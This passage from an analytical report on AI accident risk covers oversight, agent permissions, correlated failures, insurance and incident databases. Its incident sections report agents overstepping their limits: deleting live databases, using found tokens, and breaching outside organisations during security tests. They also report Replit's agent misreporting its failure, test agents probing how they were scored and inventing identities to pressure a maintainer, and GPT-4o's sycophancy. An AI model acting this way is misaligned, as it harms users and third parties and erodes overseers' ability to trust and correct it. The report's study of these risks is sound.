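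Green also argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and the agency and the supplier can then blame the official who was supposed to catch its errors. He would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before starting.

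One answer is to specify better conditions for oversight. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that clinicians can provide effective oversight only if they have the knowledge to judge the output, time to think, authority to decide and a real opportunity to intervene. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act calls for overseers with suitable training and authority, and for designs that help them remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since doctors with AI training still followed wrong advice. Some design changes have better support. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that asking people to decide before they see the machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, although it also gives up some of the time the machine was meant to save.

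Anthropic argues against laws that require human approval of every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor a system and intervene. Such rules would also suit Anthropic commercially, since it sells agents that run for hours, but its finding that people refused requests less often as the requests accumulated supports its objection to constant approvals.

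Human oversight can also correct errors after a decision has been made. A disabled person whose care hours are cut needs an official who can hear an appeal and reverse the decision, even if that official would not have caught the mistake beforehand. Green's argument is weakest against appeals, where a complaint has already drawn attention to a particular decision. But a human check can change many outcomes and still leave innocent people accused, as the UK voice recognition case showed. Appeals also offer no protection against errors that the affected person never notices.

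Green's demand for evidence is practical to meet for a single task. An agency could plant 100 known errors in its normal caseload and count how many the reviewers found, which would estimate the catch rate to within about ten percentage points. However, the work grows with the number of tasks, as it does when testing the system itself, because reviewers who are good at checking benefit calculations may be poor at checking medical summaries. For fifty kinds of work, the agency might need to plant 5,000 errors.

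## What happens to accident costs when AI systems act on their own?

If a chatbot suggests the wrong command for cleaning up a database, nothing happens until somebody runs it. The programmer may spot the mistake, or try the command on a copy first. An agent can run the command itself, and the data may be gone before the programmer has a chance to check it.

Letting an AI system act on its own affects two terms in the formula for expected losses: d, the share of failures that somebody catches in time, and c, the cost of an accident. When a system only gives advice, the user can check the advice before it does any harm, and good checking raises d. When an agent acts without asking, only checks made before the action count towards d. Somebody who notices the mistake afterwards can't prevent the accident but can lower c by stopping the agent or restoring the data. The more often an agent acts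 without approval, the more its losses depend on c.

Narrow tools can also act without approval, as Knight Capital's trading program did.

### What determines the cost of one failure

Suppose an agent repeats a wrong action until somebody stops it. The loss is:

Loss = v × s × t × (1 − r)

Here v is the damage from each wrong action, s is the number of wrong actions per hour, t is the number of hours before somebody stops the agent, and r is the share of the damage that somebody can undo. The agent's permissions set an upper limit on the total damage. For example, an agent can't spend money from an account it can't access.

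In an invented example, a shop lets an agent issue refunds, and the agent starts paying $50 to customers who aren't owed a refund. The shop can usually get three-quarters of the money back.

| Who issues the refunds | Wrong refunds | Paid out | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, 5 an hour, noticed after 8 hours | 40 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Agent, 60 an hour, noticed after 8 hours | 480 | $24,000 | $6,000 |
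| Agent, noticed after 10 minutes | 10 | $500 | $125 |
| Agent with a limit of $1,000 a day | 20 | $1,000 | $250 |
| Agent, noticed after 8 hours, paying in a form nobody can reverse | 480 | $24,000 | $24,000 |

The agent causes 12 times the loss the employee does because it works 12 times as fast. Quick detection or a spending limit reduces that loss to less than the employee's.

Some failures do all their damage at once. An agent can delete a database in seconds, so quick detection shortens the outage but doesn't save the data. The loss depends on whether the agent had permission to delete the database, and whether a usable copy exists somewhere the agent couldn't reach.

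A system's breadth affects accident risk most through permissions. Software often uses a token, a string of characters that works like a key, to show that it is allowed to do something. A narrow backup program may hold a token that allows deletion, but if its code contains no delete command, the extra permission will probably never matter. A general-purpose agent that finds the same token can write the delete command itself. An organisation that is careless with its tokens therefore takes a larger risk with the agent, even if both systems are equally reliable at their assigned work.

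### What agents have the power to do

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, has tried to measure how widely agents can act. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted "agent tools", the software connectors that link agents to things such as calendars, web browsers or bank accounts.

Most public agent tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024. Developers publish them in bundles called MCP servers. Stein collected servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and the registry Smithery, and removed duplicates and entries that were not servers. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. A language model sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people each checked 100 of these labels and agreed with 81% of them.

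Only 36% of the published tools could change anything, but their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (The AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives the starting share as 24%.) Total monthly downloads also rose, from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026.

Much of the shift came from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. An agent with a tool for one payment service can make wrong payments through that service. An agent with a browser may be able to do anything the user can do on any website where they are signed in. Stein points out that this makes permissions harder to manage, because a company can block a payment tool, but a browser has both harmless and harmful uses.

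Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service made up 18% of tools and 5% of downloads, and scientific work made up 5% and 3%. A mixed group that includes healthcare, logistics and public safety had 5% of the tools and 1% of downloads. Payments were a small field, but the number of servers that could make them rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Many of the new servers handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

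These figures describe what agents could do. Downloads count installations, each of which may lead to thousands of actions or none, and Stein had download data for only about a fifth of the servers. The study treats each installation as one use of every tool in the bundle, so a developer who wants an agent only to read files may also count as a user of the tool that deletes them. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The study also leaves out tools that companies build for themselves, which could include the most powerful ones.

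### Deleted databases and a cloud outage

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025), drawing on Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code freeze", when nothing was supposed to change, but the agent could evidently still make changes.

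The agent then generated a false statement that Lemkin could not roll the database back, but he recovered the data anyway. A less persistent user might have believed the statement and lost the data permanently. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and promised a refund, according to NDTV. He also announced that Replit would automatically keep test databases separate from live ones. News reports emphasized the agent's "confession" that it had panicked, but its explanation of the failure is unreliable because it was wrong about its own rollback function.

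*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, by the engineer Alexey Grigorev (alexeyondata), gives a timeline of a better-documented case. In February 2026, Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a file listing what it has built. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform treated everything as missing and began building duplicates.

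Grigorev stopped the work and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old file across. Claude loaded that file, and the list now included the live platform for his online courses. Claude then ran Terraform's "destroy" command, which removed the platform, its database and the automatic backups, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

Grigorev was present throughout. Claude had advised him to keep the two projects separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He also saw Claude's message that it would use the destroy command, found the reasoning logical and let it continue. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) traced the accident to the setup mistake on the new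 laptop, and Grigorev blames himself for relying too much on the agent.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS*. Its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version of the product when a login problem stopped it. The agent found a token on the developer's machine and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to remove the backups too.

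Rental businesses temporarily lost access to customer records and three months of reservations (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*). Once PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, reached Railway's chief executive, the company restored everything within 30 minutes from copies it kept elsewhere (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Much of the outage may therefore have been time spent reaching someone who could use those copies.

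Crane blamed an industry that connects agents to live systems faster than it builds protections. Railway's chief executive blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed any action. In a longer account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway accepts more of the responsibility. Its website, designed for people, already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent didn't need the website and used an older route that deleted data at once. Railway also concedes that its process for creating tokens did not make clear which level of access to choose.

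The Financial Times reported that a system in Amazon's cloud business was down for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire. Amazon disputes that AI caused the outage. It blames a person who had set up access controls wrongly, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says that the outage affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer contacted it about the outage. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's claim that a second outage hit its cloud business.

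Both accounts of the cause could be true. The agent may have made a bad decision, and an over-broad permission may have let it carry that decision out. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems, which would help against either cause. An insurer most needs to know whether an employee with the same permission would also have caused the outage, which is unclear from either account.

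### Tests that reached real organisations

The most serious known cases of 2026 happened during security tests, which developers run to find out how well their agents can break into computer systems. Developers are supposed to confine the agents to practice targets, but in several cases the agents reached real systems. These cases count as accidents because the testers did not intend to harm anyone outside the test, even though the agents' actions looked like deliberate attacks.

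During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes the test's safeguards as insufficient.

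Detection was slow given how fast these systems work. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Neither account gives a total cost for either company.

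Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One model had also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Matias and Zhang note that developers found incidents like OpenAI's only after looking for them. An agent's mistake can therefore go unnoticed for months, even at a company that specialises in studying agents.

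AISI had a similar accident between 25 and 28 July. In 122 attempts at two security challenges, it found 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action on the live internet (AISI report, quoted in Willison, 2026). These cases occurred in about ten runs, or one in 12, according to CPO Magazine's *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests*. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, Out-Law reports.

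AISI knows of no real-world harm from these actions and says it contained the incident within about an hour, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*. The activity took place over four days, so AISI is presumably counting from when staff noticed it.

The rate of one run in 12 doesn't apply to ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the models' safety filters and given them hacking tasks. Weak or misconfigured safeguards also played a part at OpenAI and Anthropic. An agent that books travel works under very different conditions. We can learn more from the tests about who bears the losses. Grigorev chose to run an agent and bore most of the trouble himself, whereas Hugging Face had not agreed to that kind of risk. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate c.

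### How far limits and backups reduce losses

Most of what agents do seems unlikely to cause a disaster. Stein finds that the action tools mainly serve occupations with medium stakes, such as computer administration. Outside finance, relatively few serve high-stakes work, and those usually handle its less dangerous parts. Medical tools can process images, for example, but not authorise prescriptions. In a survey Stein cites, 68% of those deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Anthropic similarly found that only 0.8% of its customers' agent actions appeared irreversible.

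However, Stein's ratings come from a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. The ratings apply to whole occupations, so they may not reflect a dangerous action within an ordinary job. For example, Grigorev's and Crane's agents were both doing computer administration when they deleted live databases.

A small share of irreversible actions can also lead to many accidents when a company runs many agents. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions a day, 0.8% of them are irreversible, and one in 1,000 of those is a harmful mistake. The owner of one agent can expect a little under one such accident a year, and a company with 100 of these agents can expect about 88.

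Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their deleted data back. But Grigorev and Crane both found that the backups they could see had been deleted along with the database, and they recovered only because their cloud companies held other copies. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and automatically restores one every night to check that it works. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to the route the agent had used (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). With measures like these, a small business may lose only a day's work to a deletion that could otherwise have closed it. These measures don't help when an agent sends a confidential email to the wrong person.

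Narrower permissions can prevent the accident. PocketOS's agent could not have deleted the live database with a token that worked only for the test version. Railway offered such tokens, and the agent could still have done its assigned work with one. Grigorev went further and stopped letting agents run Terraform commands at all, which is safer but gives up much of the benefit of an agent.

A company can also release an agent in stages, first letting it read data, then letting it work on a copy, and then giving it a small part of the live system. If a fault appears while the agent handles 1% of customers, it can harm only that 1%. But a short trial may miss a rare fault. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in 10,000 actions, a trial of 1,000 actions has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The trial also tests the agent only on the tasks it does during that period. A narrow tool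 will keep doing those tasks, but a general-purpose agent may later get new kinds of tasks and new permissions.

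## Can one fault hit many users at once?

When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, other companies using the same model kept their data. A faulty update to the model could have affected many of them on the same day. Failures are correlated when they tend to happen together, for example because systems share a model, a provider, training data or a design.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

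Farmers who all plant one variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applies the same idea to decision-makers who all rely on one algorithm. It shows that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse on average even when nothing unusual happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same list of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own recruiter, it gets a fresh opinion, which may correct a mistake in the first ranking.

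Kleinberg and Raghavan's result requires two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, the firm that chooses second must do better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however good the recruiters are, there is an algorithm more accurate than they are that each firm would prefer to use whatever the other does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

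The loss from sharing an algorithm can be very small. Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to a firm, and rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Recruiters rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Two firms that use recruiters hire people worth an average total of 4.48, while two firms that share the algorithm get 4.47. If the algorithm ranked the best candidate first 62% of the time, the total would rise to 4.50, and the firms would do better sharing it than using recruiters.

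*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) is also fairly reassuring about hiring. It sets a limit on how much total value such a market can lose, and finds that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. For accidents, however, the number that happen at once matters as well as the total over many years.

### Why the average can hide very bad months

Suppose N organisations use AI systems, and each has a probability p of an accident in a given month. Let r be the correlation between any two of them. It is 0 if an accident at one tells us nothing about the other, and 1 if they always have accidents together. The number of accidents in a month then has:

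Mean = Np

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

The variance measures how widely the monthly number spreads around its average. Each organisation contributes p(1 − p), and each pair adds an amount that depends on r. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of organisations, so even a small correlation matters when N is large.

If 10,000 organisations each have a 0.001 probability of an accident in a given month, the average is 10 accidents a month. If the accidents are independent, the standard deviation is about 3. If the correlation between any two organisations' accidents (r) is 0.01, the standard deviation rises to about 32, although the average is still 10.

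A standard deviation of 32 does not mean that most months look chaotic. Most months may even be better than before, as these hypothetical patterns show:

| | Ordinary month | Bad month | Frequency of bad months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | about 10 accidents | none of this kind | – |
| Shared fault, r = 0.01 | about 7 accidents | about 324 accidents | 1 in 100 |
| Rarer shared fault, r = 0.01 | about 9 accidents | about 1,009 accidents | 1 in 1,000 |

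All three patterns average 10 accidents a month. If accidents are independent, the chance of more than 30 in a month is below one in ten million. The last two patterns have the same correlation and standard deviation, but the worst month in one has three times as many accidents as the worst month in the other. An insurer or regulator who knew only p and r could not tell which of these two patterns to prepare for.

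The loss formula used earlier gives the same average loss for all three patterns if every accident causes the same loss. In practice, each accident may cause a larger loss when many happen together, so correlation can raise the average loss per accident without changing the average number of accidents. Amazon's support staff took about a day to restore Alexey Grigorev's database. If a thousand customers had needed the same help that day, some would have waited much longer.

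### How shared data links failures

One fault can hit many users most obviously when they share a model, because one change to it can affect everyone who uses it. Separate models can also fail together if they learned from the same data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses the chance that several models all get the same case wrong.

Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition, and a training set contains 1,000 randomly chosen patients. The chance that none of them has the condition is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If ten hospitals train their systems on this set, there is a 37% chance that none of the ten systems was trained on a case. If each hospital gathers its own 1,000 patients, the chance that all ten sets lack the condition is about one in 22,000.

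Training ten models on the same set does not solve this problem, because all ten lack the same information. It can help when an error comes from random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Cohen and colleagues show that, for such errors, some training methods make it much less likely that every model fails on the same case. To fix gaps in the data, developers generally need more data. With 5,000 patients in the shared set, the chance that it misses the condition falls to about 0.7%.

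Narrow tools for the same task can share data too, but a general-purpose model also links different tasks. An insurer, a hospital and a software company would once have bought separate tools from separate suppliers, and a fault in one tool would not have affected the others. If all three now use the same model, a change that makes it worse at following instructions could cause accidents at all three.

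### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On the multiple-choice questions, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched one-third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them.

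This does not prove that the models share a flaw, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For example, two schoolchildren who have never met might both write that 7 × 8 is 54. More accurate models also have fewer errors that could overlap. If two models are each wrong on 5% of questions, they can both be wrong on at most 5%, however similar their errors are.

Kim and colleagues then simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers ranked applicants randomly and independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got no interview. If all 20 employers used the same model, they would interview the same applicants and exclude the other 75%.

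Some of those applicants may have been rightly excluded because they were unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, where each employer hired one person and each applicant could accept one job, applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when employers shared a model. A shared model can therefore benefit the people it ranks highly even if it excludes the same people everywhere. Employers did best with the latest models from different companies, which were more accurate than randomly selected models but also more alike.

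*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each model estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

The models might have learned some of the outcomes in training, since Spiro asked them in 2025 about questions resolved as early as 2019. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models answered correctly and with extreme confidence. Without these, the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set. Known answers therefore do not seem to explain the result, although this check would miss a question whose outcome only one model had seen.

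Surprising events might explain more of the correlation. If three forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have an error of −0.9, even though their forecasts may have been reasonable. The correlation therefore reflects both mistakes the models share and events that hardly anyone could have predicted. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that the models really are more alike, but those figures come from a different study.

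People may also ignore correlated advice. Spiro found no sign that ChatGPT's launch had pulled Metaculus forecasters towards the models' predictions, beyond their movement towards the true outcome. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, and experienced forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

None of these numbers can be used as r in the accident formula, because the studies gave every model the same questions. Two hospitals that use the same model treat different patients, and their staff catch different errors, so the correlation between their monthly accidents could be far below 0.77. But the example with r = 0.01 shows that even a much lower correlation can produce very bad months.

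### Does using several providers help?

A company can ask models from several providers the same question and take the majority answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models made programs more reliable, but the gain was less than half of what it would have been if failures had been independent.

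Using models from different providers reduces the correlation between their errors only modestly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same provider and 0.46 between models from different providers on a mixed set of questions. In a larger test with 67 models from 21 providers, every model got the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%) wrong, so even a perfect method of choosing among their answers would have failed on those problems.

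Chen's statistical model used the correlations between pairs of models to predict that all 67 would fail only 2.3% of the time. The table of monthly accidents had the same problem, since one correlation was compatible with two very different worst months. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, and any mistake in the answer key would make all the models appear wrong. Chen also found that combining models rarely beat the best single one unless there was a good way to tell which model to trust on each question.

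A company can reduce shared errors by choosing models that behave differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models' writing by compressing it. If two models write in similar patterns, a compression program can store their texts together in less space. The pairs that differed most by this measure shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs, but they still shared more than chance would predict.

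Studies differ on whether better models fail in more similar ways. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models had more distinct patterns of failure when writing programs, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both results may be right. In the programming study, repeated runs of the same model showed little independence in their failures.

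Voting does not help if the task itself is wrong, as it was when Robodebt averaged people's income.

Using several providers helps more against faults in one company's service, such as an outage or a bad update. If a hospital keeps a second provider's model ready, it can switch when the first one starts behaving oddly. One working alternative is enough, even if the two models share many weaknesses. But the hospital has to test both models, and somebody has to notice the fault.

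### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and made it too inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring showed that something was wrong. Late that night, OpenAI reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days, although a partial fix came after about three.

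ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update reached at most that many people, because not everyone will have used the new version before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI did not estimate how many people came to harm. If the flattery had led one in a million users to make a seriously damaging decision, that would have been 500 people.

The cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had limited flattery.

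OpenAI's tests before release had a similar weakness. A small number of users tried the update and liked it, but people can like flattery, so this test was poorly suited to catching the problem. A check gives much less protection when it depends on the same signal that caused the fault, in this case users' approval. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway.

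A flattering model can also weaken human review. Somebody who asks it to check a business plan may hear that the plan is excellent and stop looking for mistakes. The update could have both increased errors and made users less likely to catch them.

### Fixing everyone's system at once

A central provider can also fix a fault for every user at once. OpenAI's customers didn't have to download the old version or know that anything had gone wrong. Separately installed software can stay faulty for much longer, because each owner has to learn about the problem and install the update.

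A fault in a shared service can reach more organisations than one in a separately installed tool but cause less total exposure if it is fixed sooner. Suppose a shared fault affects 10,000 organisations for four days, a total of 40,000 days of exposure. If a similar fault in a separately installed tool affects 1,000 organisations, and they take 60 days on average to update it, the total is 60,000 days.

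If the provider took ten days to notice the fault, the shared service would produce 100,000 days of exposure, and the comparison would reverse. So the advantage of a central fix depends heavily on how quickly the provider notices the fault. Flattery was fairly easy to notice because millions of people could see it in their own conversations. A small increase in wrong drug doses would be harder to spot, since each user would see only a few answers.

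A quick repair can also be incomplete. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy had no easy fix and affected the whole industry. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms involving ChatGPT users. The retirement and the lawsuits concern GPT-4o and ChatGPT generally and don't show what the April update caused.

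The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that an internal team had warned about sycophancy in a planned update, but managers prioritized user engagement. If the report refers to the April update, it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The harm would still have been unintended, but OpenAI would have had clearer warning of it.

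### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. His theory concerns systems that have both complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts affect each other in ways operators do not expect or cannot understand at the time. Coupling is tight when trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in.

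In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) apply the theory to AI and argue that giving AI components a broader role makes the whole system harder to understand, which leads to more accidents of this kind. They also warn that extra safety equipment can add confusion. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, two pressure gauges gave operators conflicting information. An AI system's false account of its own failure, such as the one Replit's agent gave Jason Lemkin, could mislead people in the same way.

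The GPT-4o update fits part of the theory. Several changes that looked good separately had a bad effect together, and the release reached ChatGPT's users within two days. But the coupling was looser than in a nuclear plant, because people could read an answer and ignore it. An agent that changes live databases without approval is more tightly coupled, because its next action may depend on a mistake nobody has noticed yet.

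Research on highly reliable organisations challenges Perrow's pessimism. Some organisations, such as aircraft carrier crews, do dangerous and complicated work for years without a major accident. Williams and Yampolskiy list features these organisations share, including backup systems, constant training, careful procedures and a culture of watching for small problems.

The disagreement is partly about who makes decisions. Perrow thought that tightly coupled systems need central control while complex ones need local decisions, and that an organisation cannot have both. Reliability researchers reply that it can, by setting goals and safety standards centrally, training everyone in them, and then letting the people closest to a problem act quickly.

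Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two views by considering how organisations change over time. An organisation may be very reliable at first, but people gradually take shortcuts because nothing goes wrong. When an emergency forces every part to work closely together again, they are no longer prepared. He and colleagues found that human code review declined at the software company they studied, which could be an early sign of this, although the rate of reverted changes there had not risen.

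Shrivastava and colleagues also object to the word "inevitable" on practical grounds. If a system would have a disaster once in 10,000 years and will run for 20, the inevitability hardly matters. Perrow's theory identifies features that make accidents more likely but gives no accident rate, so it cannot establish that general-purpose systems have more accidents than narrow tools.

It is not clear how well AI companies could copy highly reliable organisations. Those organisations limit how much they learn by trial and error, because an error could be disastrous. OpenAI, by contrast, says real-world use helps it find subtle problems its tests miss. Releasing an update in stages can limit the damage from a fault, but only if the company measures more than whether users like the update.

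### Why insurers worry about many claims together

Insurance works best when accidents are independent, because an insurer uses premiums from many customers to pay the few who have an accident. An insurer of the 10,000 organisations in the earlier example would expect 10 claims a month on average, but with a correlation of 0.01 it might need enough money for a month with 324 or even 1,009 claims.

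Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images or code) in January 2026. Insurers can add the exclusions to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures people or damages their property. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation when they arise from generative AI. A second removes cover only for defamation and similar harms, and a third applies to policies for products and completed work.

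These exclusions would apply to most general-purpose systems, because those systems generate text or code, but probably not to a program like MiDAS, which followed fixed rules. A company could therefore lose cover for a chatbot and keep it for a narrow tool that had caused more accidents.

The exclusions are optional, so their existence does not show how many policies contain them. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI risks. AIG said it had no plans at that time to apply its exclusions.

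Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once from a mistake by one AI provider.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. One claim of that size would be minor for an insurer, but if the airline had owed the same amount to each of 100,000 passengers for the same wrong answer, the total would have been about C$81 million.

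An exclusion suggests that an insurer is uncertain about losses, but it doesn't prove that any have occurred. The insurer may have paid large claims, but it may also have too few past claims to set a price, or want to sell AI cover separately. When Verisk's exclusions took effect, insurers had little claims history for generative AI.

Some insurers do sell such cover. Munich Re, a large reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has offered insurance for the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay for legal claims when an AI system performs worse than expected. It might apply, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A bad update could cause such a drop for many policyholders at once.

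An insurer can reduce this risk by limiting how many of its customers depend on one provider. Suppose the 10,000 organisations are split equally among ten providers, with a correlation of 0.01 between customers of the same provider and none between customers of different providers. The standard deviation of monthly claims then falls from about 32 to about 10. If the correlation between customers of different providers is 0.005 instead of zero, the standard deviation falls only to about 24.

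## What do AI incident databases count?

An insurer with few AI claims of its own might turn to public records of AI incidents. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both have grown quickly, but most of their entries come from published reports, and each has its own rules about which reports to include.

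### How an event gets into the record

Editors at the AI Incident Database start from published reports, such as news articles, court filings and company disclosures. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near miss that the system helped cause, and at least one source that supports the account. To judge cause, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. They don't investigate every claim themselves, so an entry records an allegation rather than a proven fact.

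The database combines reports about the same event into a single entry. In October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents based on 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

These rules leave out most errors. A wrong answer from a chatbot usually doesn't count if nobody relies on it. A near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, a robot's dangerous movement counts if a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. A system with good built-in safeguards will therefore have fewer recorded near misses than one that depends on alert people, even if both go wrong equally often.

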